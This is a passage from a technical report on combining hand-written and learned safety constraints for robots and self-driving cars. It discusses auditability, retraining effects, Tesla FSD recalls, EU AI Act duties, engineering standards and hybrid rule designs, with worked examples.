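Written rules need fewer entries, but the text alone is not enough, as Knox and colleagues found with published driving rewards. The reason for a limit is especially easy to lose because the code runs without it. Suppose the 0.2 in the hazard cost allowed 0.1 for the robot's body and 0.1 for clearance. An engineer who knew this would see that a wider robot needs a larger number.

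Records of a training run still don't explain a single verdict. One way to connect the two is to measure the influence of each demonstration:

$$I(z,s)=\hat c(s;D)-\hat c(s;D\setminus z)$$

Here ĉ(s; D) is the score of state s after training on the full set of demonstrations D, and D∖z is that set without demonstration z. Directly calculating the effect of removing each of 500 demonstrations takes 500 extra training runs. The influence function takes less computation. It estimates how the weights would shift if one demonstration counted slightly less, but it can be unreliable for deep networks. ICL adds another difficulty, because leaving out one demonstration also changes the policies trained during the process.

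Some methods from earlier sections are easier to trace. Chou and colleagues derive each unsafe square from particular demonstrated routes, so they can list the demonstrations behind each prohibition. An engineer who doubts the 20.67 in the highway formula can look up the slowest recordings.

### Editing a threshold and retraining a network

Suppose a team learns from an accident that 0.2 is too small a distance for the hazard cost and changes it to 0.3. The verdict changes only for positions that are between 0.2 and 0.3 from the centre of one hazard and not already within 0.2 of the centre of another. The affected area is at most π(0.3² − 0.2²), or about 0.16, for each hazard. A reviewer can work this out before anyone runs the program.

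Retraining a learned constraint to correct its verdict in one state can change its verdicts in others, because each weight can affect many states. Suppose a constraint has only two weights, a and b, and sets the minimum gap to a + bv, where v is the speed. The algorithm chooses a and b by least squares from the gaps in three groups of recordings. If the team decides that the gap at 10 metres per second was too short, replaces those recordings and trains again, the new weights can also change the minimum gap at other speeds.

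| Speed | Gap in old recordings | Old limit | Gap in new recordings | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 20 m | 30 m | 28.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m | 43.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 60 m | 60 m | 58.3 m |
| 40 m/s | None | 80 m | None | 73.3 m |

The team got most of the longer gap it wanted at low speed. But the limit at 40 metres per second fell by nearly 7 metres, even though the recordings at higher speeds hadn't changed. A neural network is more flexible than a straight line, so its changes may stay closer to the speeds in the new data, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

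The usual precaution is to run the old and new networks on the same recorded states and list every verdict that changed. If 100,000 independent scenes produce no unexpected changes, the rate of such changes in similar traffic is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence, but states that lead to accidents may be even rarer.

The right repair also depends on whether the learned constraint forbids too much or too little. More recordings of safe driving can correct a constraint that forbids too much, but if it misses a hazard, the team has to remove misleading recordings, revise the nominal reward or add labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. A crash provides at least one such example, but the team still has to decide which other states are similar enough to forbid.

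Some learned constraints are more predictable. The method of Lindner and colleagues permits any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. Adding a demonstrator can therefore expand the set of permitted policies but never shrink it. If a demonstrator is found to be unsafe, removing that person's data excludes only the policies whose totals are not a weighted average of the remaining demonstrators' totals. An auditor can state the effect of either change in advance, much as with an edited threshold.

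Retraining may undo edits to a learned formula. If somebody deletes the lower speed limit from the highway formula and the team later retrains on the same recordings, the limit may come back, so somebody has to record the deletion and the reason for it.

Editing a written rule may change its verdicts in only a few cases, but it can change the robot's behavior more widely. If the team enlarges the hazards by changing 0.2 to 0.3 in the rule, it then has to retrain the robot or add a filter to its controller. The robot's fastest route between the larger hazards may then go through the vase, since there is no penalty for hitting it.

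### Tesla's rolling stops and red lights

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), provides a real comparison between programmed and learned behaviour, although neither kind was an ICL constraint. In October 2020, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update with a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way-stop junction, where every driver is supposed to stop, without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) gives seven conditions, which in shortened form are:

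```
allow a rolling stop if:
    the function is on in the FSD settings
    and the car is approaching an all-way stop
    and its speed is below 5.6 mph
    and it detects no relevant moving cars near the junction
    and it detects no relevant pedestrians or bicyclists there
    and there is sufficient visibility
    and every road into the junction has a limit of 30 mph or less
otherwise: stop completely
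```

Tesla met the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. An update switched the function off. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

Accountability worked fairly well in this case. The company could explain the cause in half a page, and the regulator could discuss the exact conditions with it. The effect of the repair is also easy to state. The cars now have to stop even when all the other conditions hold. The report doesn't name the programmer who wrote the function, and doesn't need to, because the manufacturer files the report and carries out the recall.

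The readable rule didn't do this by itself, though. The first meeting in Tesla's chronology took place almost 15 months after the release. The rule also depends heavily on the car's perception. A reader can understand "no relevant pedestrians" without knowing which pedestrians count as relevant or how often the cameras miss one, and the same is true of "sufficient visibility". In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how well FSD detects and responds to poor visibility, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis.

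The next large recall, in February 2023, concerned a wider range of behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because FSD could act unsafely around junctions, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane, and didn't always follow speed limits. Nobody seems to have designed these faults, so they are harder to trace to a decision than the rolling stop.

Tesla's release notes for version 12 described a neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. If many of the drivers in such clips roll through stop signs, a network can learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule that allows it.

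In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that about 2.88 million vehicles have the system and counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in all. In six of the crashes, a car had entered a junction against a red light. In other incidents, cars moved into oncoming lanes.

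No list of conditions explains these violations, so NHTSA asked for the material from which somebody might work out an explanation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers, among other things:

- the versions of the vehicle software, the FSD software and the map at the time of each incident;
- a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do;
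- every relevant change to the system since production began, with the reason for it and Tesla's assessment of its effect on safety;
- the engineering groups or suppliers responsible for each relevant test.

The comparison with 2022 is not entirely fair to learned systems. The rolling stop was intended, while running red lights was presumably a malfunction, and malfunctions in ordinary code can also take a long time to explain. The investigation also covers all versions of FSD, so some incidents may involve older, programmed behaviour.

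NHTSA's letter defines "Tesla" to include past and present employees, subsidiaries, contractors, consultants and law firms involved with the alleged defect, so the company can't avoid a question by pointing to a supplier. Tesla classifies FSD as a system that needs constant supervision, which leaves the driver responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is therefore looking at whether the car's unexpected manoeuvres left drivers enough warning and time to intervene.

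Several incidents in the investigation happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but doesn't describe how. Correcting the map of that junction would be as local as editing a threshold, but cars might still misread similar signals elsewhere. Retraining might help at other junctions, but somebody would have to check that it hadn't made any of them worse.

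An oversight body that gets its information from the company it is investigating has trouble checking that company's answers. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, and that this exposed dangerous gaps in the data the agency collects.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require many of these records for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed even if the technical standards are late.

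The Act treats written and learned constraints differently. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, software that only executes rules defined by people is not an AI system, so the Act doesn't cover it, however dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning counts as an AI technique, so an agent trained under a hand-written cost function is covered. Inductive logic programming, which Deane and Ray's system uses, is also on the Commission's list. Two controllers could therefore enforce the same rule but have different legal status because a person wrote the rule for one and an algorithm inferred it for the other.

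The European Commission's edition of *Annex IV* lists the documents required for systems the Act covers. They include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, a description of changes over its life, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These requirements apply to both written and learned constraints. Design choices include a hand-written cost and its budget, and the nominal reward behind a learned constraint. If the team trained on data, it must also document where the data came from and how it obtained and selected them. The list doesn't specifically mention the dynamics of the demonstrators' machines, so a company could easily leave them out unless it recognised them as an assumption.

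The largest difference is in *Article 10* (European Commission's edition), which concerns data. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must identify gaps and state what they assume the data represent. If this applied to the highway formula, the provider would have to address the missing traffic jams. For systems developed without training a model, the article covers only the test data. It therefore doesn't require people who write rules by hand to identify situations they failed to consider, although people often leave out what seems too obvious to write. The Act's separate duty to manage risks may fill part of that gap.

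An agent trained in a simulator under a written cost function learns from experience that it generates itself, and lawyers could argue about whether that experience is a training data set.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it, whether its parts are written or learned. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for reducing this bias as unevenly divided between the companies that provide systems and those that use them. Overseers can check an alarm against a written rule such as "keep 20 metres away", but they have little against which to check a bare score of 0.4 from a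 network.

The amended Act makes it harder for companies involved in the same system to blame one another. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. This rule would cover a firm that sold a constraint network but not a volunteer who published a cost function under a free licence, so a company that used the volunteer's function would have to examine it without such help.

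The postponement may also affect repairs. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that retrained a faulty constraint could therefore bring the whole system under the new rules, which might tempt it to leave the fault unfixed. A small edit to a written threshold seems less likely to count as a significant change, though that would depend on its effect.

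Most of the robots and vehicles in the research on learned constraints would come under laws other than the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that for motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, the Act mostly relies on the legislation for each industry. The amendment added machinery to this group. The Act's articles on documentation, data and oversight don't apply directly to these products, so lawmakers have to add similar requirements to each industry's rules. For motorcycles and similar vehicles, the wording given in DATUREX's *Art. 104 AI Act* says only that the Commission must take the requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. For machinery, which would include many warehouse robots, the Commission must add corresponding rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

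The amended Act also requires different expertise to assess the two kinds of system. Independent assessment bodies receive one code for symbolic AI and expert systems and others for machine learning, including systems that learn from their environment. A body with only the first code could check a knowledge base of hand-written rules but not a network trained on demonstrations.

### Standards for vehicles and aircraft

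Engineering standards go into more detail than the Act, and companies can adopt them before any law requires it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It prescribes neither rules nor networks. The developer could support a written limit by citing the reason for the number and a test of the code. For a learned limit, the developer would have to cover the training data and explain why the test results should hold on the road.

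ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements existing standards on electronic faults and on functions that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. Its additions include safety requirements for AI components and a managed life cycle for data, which would cover how a team collects, checks and updates its demonstrations.

In conventional aircraft software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and each requirement to a test. They can't do this with a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning therefore adds "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model.

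The guidance still calls for a written description of what the function must do and the conditions in which it will operate. That is a problem for ICL, which people often use because they can't state what the function must do. An applicant could write down the conditions in which the experts flew and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, but would still have to convince the agency that the network forbids the right things.

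## Combining stated rules with a learned residual constraint

Even when people can't state everything a machine must avoid, they can usually state some of it. The owner of Kim and colleagues' household robot might write "keep away from the stove" but forget to mention the plates. One compromise is to write down the limits people can state and learn only the rest from demonstrations. The learned part is a residual constraint, and the written and learned parts together are a hybrid constraint.

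An auditor can check the written rules by reading them, but this is little help if the network can override them. A design preserves a written rule if every policy that complies with the hybrid also complies with the rule on its own, under the rule's original budget, no matter how bad the network is.

### Six ways to join the parts

In this table, J_W is a policy's average total cost under the written rule and κ_W is that rule's budget. J_L and κ_L are the same quantities for the learned part.

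| Design | What the agent may do | Does it preserve the written rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by either part | Take only actions that both parts allow | Yes |
| Separate budgets | Follow any policy with J_W ≤ κ_W and J_L ≤ κ_L | Yes |
| One budget for the summed cost | Follow any policy with J_W + J_L ≤ κ | Only if J_L is never negative and κ is no larger than κ_W |
| Learned number in a written template | Whatever the template allows with that number filled in | It keeps the form, but the strictness only if people set a minimum |
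| Priority ranking | Follow the policy that does best on the top rule, then on the next, and so on | It keeps the priority of rules ranked above the learned one, but as a preference |
| Learned exceptions | Take actions that the rule allows or the network excuses | No, until somebody has checked every exception |

With a veto, if the written part allows the set of actions A_W and the learned part allows A_L, the agent has to choose from A_W ∩ A_L. This set lies inside A_W, so the learned part can't permit an action that the written part forbids. Separate budgets work the same way, with sets of policies instead of sets of actions. They need no new theory, because the constrained Markov decision process that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey can have any number of costs, each with its own budget.

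Neither proof depends on the quality of the network. A network that forbade states at random would make a robot less useful, but it wouldn't permit anything that the written rule forbids. The proofs don't correct faults in the written rule, so a hazard budget of 10 still allows ten steps inside a hazard. They also apply only to policies that comply with the hybrid, and training may fail to produce such a policy.

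### Adding the two costs

Engineers may prefer a single cost because many training algorithms handle one constraint more easily than two. The written rule survives the merger under two conditions, which the following line shows:

$$J_W=(J_W+J_L)-J_L\le\kappa-J_L\le\kappa\le\kappa_W$$

The second inequality needs J_L to be zero or more, and the last needs a total budget no larger than the rule's own.

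Suppose the written rule has a budget of 0 and the learned residual constraint has a budget of 5. Merging them into a total budget of 5 lets an agent that incurs no residual cost use all 5 units on violations of the written rule. If each step in a hazard costs 1, the agent is allowed five steps in hazards that the written rule bans.

If the total budget is 0, no policy can comply, because the network of Anwar and colleagues gives every action a tiny cost. An engineer therefore has a good reason to raise the budget, but a policy could then use any increase to break the written rule. Separate budgets avoid this, since the engineer can give the residual a small allowance and leave the rule's budget at 0.

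Negative scores cause a less obvious failure. Zhang and colleagues' network gives safe states negative scores and unsafe states positive ones, which works for their purpose of checking whether a score is above zero. But if someone adds up the scores to measure total constraint violation, 100 safe steps at −0.05 each contribute −5, which can offset 5 points the agent later accumulates in a hazard. The score in Qadri and colleagues' theorem is also negative wherever the expert goes more often than the learner, so it can cause the same problem. Replacing every negative score with zero before adding prevents safe steps from offsetting unsafe ones.

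### When the two parts leave nothing to do

Letting a learned constraint veto actions can preserve a written rule but leave the agent with no permitted action. For example, a car has no permitted braking rate if a written rule requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid a wall, while a constraint learned from drivers in dense traffic forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² to protect the car behind.

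In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) call constraints compatible in a given state if at least one control input satisfies all of them. Linear inequalities are incompatible if they can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added so that the control input cancels and a false statement remains. With u as the braking rate, the two requirements are u − 4 ≥ 0 and 3 − u ≥ 0. Adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so they are incompatible.

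Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower limits on a system's outputs are compatible whenever the system meets certain conditions. But the result doesn't account for limits on the inputs, such as maximum braking force, and a neural constraint rarely takes the form of an upper and a lower limit. *SafeSpace* (2026), which combines several safety constraints on spacecraft, adds auxiliary variables to keep the combination feasible.

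In a small model, a team can look for dead ends, or states with no permitted action, before deployment. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) treat these states as forbidden. They then forbid every action certain to lead to a forbidden state, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. If this process forbids the starting state, no policy can comply with the hybrid.

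Separate budgets can also conflict, because every policy that meets the rule's budget may exceed the residual's. In either design, someone has to decide in advance what the agent should do when it can't satisfy both parts. They could, for example, rank the written rule above the network and have the agent obey only the rule.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) build the whole specification out of rankings. They worked on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, and they start from the premise that a car has to do something even when every option is bad. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, it could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with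 people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least slow down.

A priority order settles conflicts between rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the collision rule outranks the lane rule, a car that can't stop in time will cross a double line to avoid an obstacle. People can leave two rules unranked when they don't mind which one is broken.

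Censi and colleagues warn that adding a rule can upset the existing order, but prove that adding it at the bottom never does. If x was strictly better than y before, it did better on some existing rule, and that rule outranks the new one. Adding a learned rule at the top, however, can reverse a choice. Suppose x obeys the written rule and has a learned violation of 0.2, while y breaks the written rule and has a learned violation of 0.1. The car should choose x, but it chooses y if the learned rule comes first.

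They advise learning details such as the clearance from obstacles, and ranking the rules that protect safety above them. The car can then adapt to local habits, they write, "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". This is true of the hazards that the top rules cover, but a residual constraint is supposed to cover hazards that nobody wrote down. If it ranked at the very bottom, it would come below the rule that prefers shorter routes. Two routes rarely have exactly the same length, so a learned rule about plates would almost never affect the choice.

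A residual meant for safety should therefore rank below the written safety rules but above convenience. The written rules keep their priority, which is easiest to see when all the rules are in a single order. In that case, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) calculates the best policy by finding the policies that do best on the top rule, then keeping whichever of those do best on the next rule, and so on down the list. A learned rule in third place can only narrow the set left by the first two.

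Wongpiromsarn also gives each rule a threshold, below which all policies count as equally good under that rule. Without thresholds, lower-priority rules would have little influence under uncertainty, because two policies rarely have exactly the same collision risk. But if the written hazard rule has a threshold of 10, the learned rule can rank a policy with a hazard cost of 9 above one with a cost of 0.

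Priorities may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests based on rulebooks, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress ahead of the rules of the road. If a network selects which order applies, it can lower a written rule's priority without changing the rule's text, so an auditor has to examine that selection too.

### Why large weights are not a ranking

Applying a strict ranking takes one calculation per rule and another for performance, which may be too slow for a moving car. Engineers often use a weighted sum of violations instead, with much larger weights for safety. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this amounts to giving all the rules equal rank.

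Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their simulated driving controller has four tiers of rules (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), each weighted far more heavily than the one below. They call this a priority bias because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. The controller records how far it departs from each rule ten times a second, so an auditor can still find out afterwards which rules it violated.

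The form of the penalty matters as much as the size of the weights. Suppose a violation of size v brings a benefit of 2v, and the penalty is wv², where w is the weight. The benefit minus the penalty is highest when v is 1/w, which is 0.01 for a weight of 100 and stays above zero however large the weight is. If the penalty is wv instead, the best choice is no violation for any weight above 2.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for convex problems, in which a mixture of two possible plans is also possible. With squared penalties, no finite weight reproduces a strict ranking if a higher rule and a lower goal conflict at the limit. With simple penalties, some weights can reproduce it exactly, but the right ones depend on the traffic. In simulated driving, no single set of weights stayed valid for a whole scenario,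 and a typical set was no longer valid by the next time step. The calibrated weights for the different tiers were nearly equal in nine of eleven scenario types. An auditor therefore can't conclude from weights of 100, 10 and 1 that safety always comes first.

### Learning a number in a written template

A template is a written rule with a blank in it, such as "stay at least __ metres from a hazard", and the demonstrations supply the number. Zhang and colleagues have a method for this besides their neural one. It has four steps:

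1. Fit a model of the robot's movements to one expert run.
2. For each step of the run, calculate whether a small change would have increased the reward.
3. Let the constraint account for such missed gains, but only at steps where the expert is exactly at the limit.
4. Choose the limit that leaves the least unexplained, without making any step of the expert's run a violation.

Zhang and colleagues tested round obstacles with a known centre and unknown size, as well as the lines that two robots had to stay above. For a simulated swimmer, the method estimated a squared radius of 0.0484 instead of 0.04, which gives a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20. For a quadcopter, it found the exact value. Its worst estimate was for the four-legged robot, whose demonstrations also left the most unexplained in step 4. An auditor could ask for the unexplained amount and treat a high value as a warning sign.

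A template preserves the form of the rule. If the rule sets a minimum distance from a hazard, moving farther away can't turn a permitted position into a forbidden one, whatever distance the method learns. A reader can also see and question that number. But the template doesn't guarantee that the number is strict enough. For the four-legged robot, a competing method with the same template set the threshold too low.

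A written minimum fixes this. If people are sure that the robot needs at least 0.2 and the demonstrations suggest a distance d, the rule can use the larger of the two:

$$d_{\text{used}}=\max(0.2,\ d)$$

A robot that keeps this distance always keeps a distance of at least 0.2, so the design preserves the written rule as a veto does. A written maximum would similarly limit how restrictive the learned constraint could be.

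The data may also fit more than one value for the limit. If an expert never came closer than 0.35 to a hazard, and nothing suggests that the expert wanted to, any minimum distance up to 0.35 fits. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) keeps all the values that fit the demonstrations, alongside a set of known constraints. An engineer could then use the strictest value or report the range to the auditor.

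The template can also be wrong. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) represents complicated unsafe regions as unions of boxes. Its guarantees can fail if the true region needs more boxes than the template contains. The demonstrations can't show how many boxes are enough, because the experts may never have gone near some hazards.

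### Letting the network grant exceptions

The designs so far use the network to add restrictions, to fill in a number or to choose between policies. Sometimes, though, the written rule itself is too strict. In Deane and Ray's traffic simulation, for example, the agent had to leave the road to get past a pothole. People often know when it is acceptable to break a familiar rule, and *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) turns psychologists' studies of this ability into a test for language models.

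If the network exempts a set of actions E from the written rule, the agent may choose from A_W ∪ E. This set contains everything the written rule allows and possibly more, so one wrongly exempted action is enough to let the agent break the rule. The proof for vetoes doesn't apply here, and no property of the written text can replace it.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) sets out what each side gains in a mathematical model of an agent that learns from human approval. A built-in prohibition never produces a violation, but it can't be corrected by experience if it was wrong. A learned disposition can be corrected, but its probability of a violation after n experiences of a situation is

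$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

where α and β describe the agent's initial disposition. If both are 1, the probability falls to 1% after 98 experiences and 0.1% after 998, but it never reaches zero.

Even exceptions written by people can have surprising effects. In the formal system of *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a later permission adds an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition, while a later broad prohibition cancels earlier permissions that fall under it. The same sentences can therefore permit different things in a different order. If a network kept adding permissions to such a system, they would always override the broader prohibitions that came before them.

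In a safer arrangement, the network only suggests exceptions. A reviewer considers each suggestion and adds the accepted ones to the rule with their conditions, such as "the car may cross the line to pass a stationary obstacle if the other lane is clear for 200 metres". The hybrid is then an ordinary written rule, but longer. Review takes time, however, and a car that meets an unlisted situation has to obey the old rule until the exception is approved.

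### Learning only what the rules leave out

A team could train a network on demonstrations in the usual way and then add written rules. The network would already have learned many of the same rules. If the team later reduced a written minimum distance from 0.3 to 0.2, the network might still enforce 0.3, and the edit would have no effect.

The remedy is to impose the written rules first, then learn constraints only from avoidance that those rules don't explain. Scobee and Sastry's method already does this by starting from a nominal model, which includes the reward and every stated limit, and adding further constraints one at a time.

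The method assumes that experts choose higher-reward runs more often, with probability proportional to e^R for a run with total reward R. Suppose that with no rules, the model predicts that 50% of a delivery robot's runs will cross a pond, 30% will cross a flower bed and 20% will follow the path. All the demonstrations follow the path. Without written rules, the algorithm would forbid the pond first because that removes the largest share of the predicted runs. If a written rule already forbids the pond, the model predicts that 60% of the remaining runs will cross the flower bed and 40% will follow the path. The algorithm then learns only to forbid the flower bed, which makes every demonstration 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely.

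In general, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Calculate which runs the model expects under the written rules and the constraints learned so far.
2. Consider every single state, action or feature that no demonstration contains.
3. Find the one whose prohibition would remove the largest share of the expected runs.
4. Measure how much closer this would bring the model to the demonstrations. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, stop without adding the constraint. Otherwise, add it and return to step 1.

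The algorithm adds one small constraint at a time and stops at a threshold, which keeps it from forbidding everything that the demonstrations don't contain. Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on how far this step-by-step choice can fall short of the best one. With two constraints, for example, it removes at least 75% as many expected runs as the best possible pair.

The improvement in step 4 is the fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments. When actions have certain outcomes, prohibiting a share p of the expected runs reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), so a constraint passes the threshold only if

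$$-\ln(1-p)>0.1\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>0.095$$

A pit that only 5% of the expected runs would cross is therefore never added to the constraint, however deadly it is. In a test on a nine-by-nine grid, the method missed a forbidden diagonal move because an agent heading for the goal would rarely have made it anyway. Lowering the threshold finds more constraints but also produces more false ones, especially when there are few demonstrations.

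Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned a nominal reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so the residual constraint only had to account for what had changed. The method found the obstacle, but not every square of it, and also forbade three free squares.

Later work removed some of the method's limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to systems whose actions have uncertain outcomes. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) divides a continuous system into cells and shows on a pendulum that the inferred constraints still work in the original system. For a neural network, the equivalent is to make the learner obey the written rules whenever it trains a policy, so that the network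 has to capture only the remaining differences from the experts' behavior.

The team has to check the recordings against the written rules first, because Scobee and Sastry's model gives zero probability to any demonstration that breaks a stated rule. The check can also reveal problems before anyone trains a network. If 3% of the recorded drivers leave less than the written gap, the drivers may be careless, the rule may be too strict, or the code may measure the gap differently.

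The residual also absorbs every mistake in the nominal model. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that includes accelerations of up to 12 m/s². If the recorded car's engine could manage only 4 m/s², the learned limit would be 4 m/s², which describes the engine and has nothing to do with safety.

A residual is also specific to the version of the written rules used in training. If a rule kept both the learner and the experts out of the pond, the training data includes no visits to the pond, and the network's scores there are arbitrary. A team that later deletes the rule can't rely on the residual to replace it, so the team has to keep that version of the rules with the network's weights.

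### Testing a residual against the physics

When the written rule describes the harm itself, an auditor can predict part of what the residual should contain. The test below follows from Qadri and colleagues' theory, but they don't propose it, and it would need trials on real networks.

Suppose the written rule states the failure set F, such as touching a wall. Under Qadri and colleagues' assumptions, ideal ICL recovers the BRT, which adds the stopping distance. Taking away the part that people have already written leaves the ideal residual:

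$$R_{\text{ideal}}=\text{BRT}(F)\setminus F$$

For a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 m/s², this is a strip that extends 25 metres from the wall. If the network forbids a 40-metre strip, braking distance accounts for only the first 25 metres, and the remaining 15 need another explanation.

The formula applies if the team learned the whole constraint and then subtracted F, or if the written rule only blocked actions one step at a time during training. In the second case, the learner could still drive into the strip, so the residual had to cover it. But if the learner had to satisfy the written rule over whole runs, a well-trained one would have stayed out of the strip as the experts did, so the ideal residual would be empty. The network's scores inside the strip would then mean little.

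There are three main explanations for the extra 15 metres:

- **Caution.** The experts reacted slowly, braked gently or liked to leave a margin.
- **An unstated hazard.** Something in front of the wall is dangerous, and nobody wrote it down.
- **Missing data.** The experts had no reason to go there, or nobody recorded them when they did.

One measurement can't distinguish these explanations, but several of them predict different distances at other speeds. The table shows how far from the wall the forbidden strip should extend.

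| Reason for the extra 15 m at 20 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaction time of 0.75 seconds | 13.75 m | 40 m | 78.75 m |
| Gentle braking at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 90 m |
| A fixed hazard 15 m in front of the wall | 21.25 m | 40 m | 71.25 m |

If the network forbids about 21 metres at the lowest speed and 71 metres at the highest, somebody should inspect the ground in front of the wall. If the distances are consistent with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the margin may be right for a human driver but unnecessary for a computer that reacts in 0.1 seconds. The company can then decide whether to keep the margin and record its reasons.

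Missing data need not follow such a pattern. The auditor can count how many recorded runs entered the strip and check whether entering it would have earned the experts any reward. The method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson gives a more exact answer when its assumptions hold, by classifying each state as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or "unsure".

For states in the unsure group, the team can collect new demonstrations with deliberately chosen start and goal points, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. The team could give the expert a task that is quicker to complete by driving through the strip, preferably in a simulator at first. If the expert drives through, the network was too restrictive there. If the expert takes the slower route, the auditor can ask why, and the answer may be a rule that belongs in the written part.

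The test can also reveal that a network forbids too little. If it forbids only 20 metres when the calculation gives 25, the demonstrators' car may have had better brakes than the calculation assumes, since braking at 10 m/s² from this speed takes 20 metres. If the brakes were no better, the network misses a hazard in the remaining 5 metres, and the team can add the calculated strip to the written rule without retraining anything.

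## Hybrid systems that have been built and tested

The learned part of a hybrid system may not improve the agent's behaviour, even if the design preserves a written rule. The best evidence comes from simulated driving, where researchers have compared a written cost, a learned cost and a combination of the two.

### Adding a learned correction to a driving rule

Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-S*, started with an existing planner that scores 256 candidate paths and follows the best one. They then adjusted the scores with a cost map, a grid around the car in which each cell has a cost. If r is the planner's own score for a path and c is the cost along it, the new score is

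$$r'=r+\lambda\log\big(1-\sigma(c)\big)$$

The function σ converts c into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the map's weight. The added term is about −0.7λ when σ(c) is 0.5 and −4.6λ when it is 0.99. This is a penalty, so a path with a high enough r can still be chosen despite a high cost.

The tests compared a hand-designed map, a learned map, and the hand-designed map with a learned correction added. The table gives average driving scores out of 100, which cover collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

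| Cost map | All 12,147 scenes | 990 hard scenes | 2,961 medium scenes | 8,196 easy scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.29 | 24.18 | 85.74 | 96.95 |
| Hand-designed | 89.36 | 39.27 | 85.89 | 96.66 |
| Learned | 89.07 | 56.47 | 83.63 | 94.62 |
| Hand-designed with learned correction | 88.88 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

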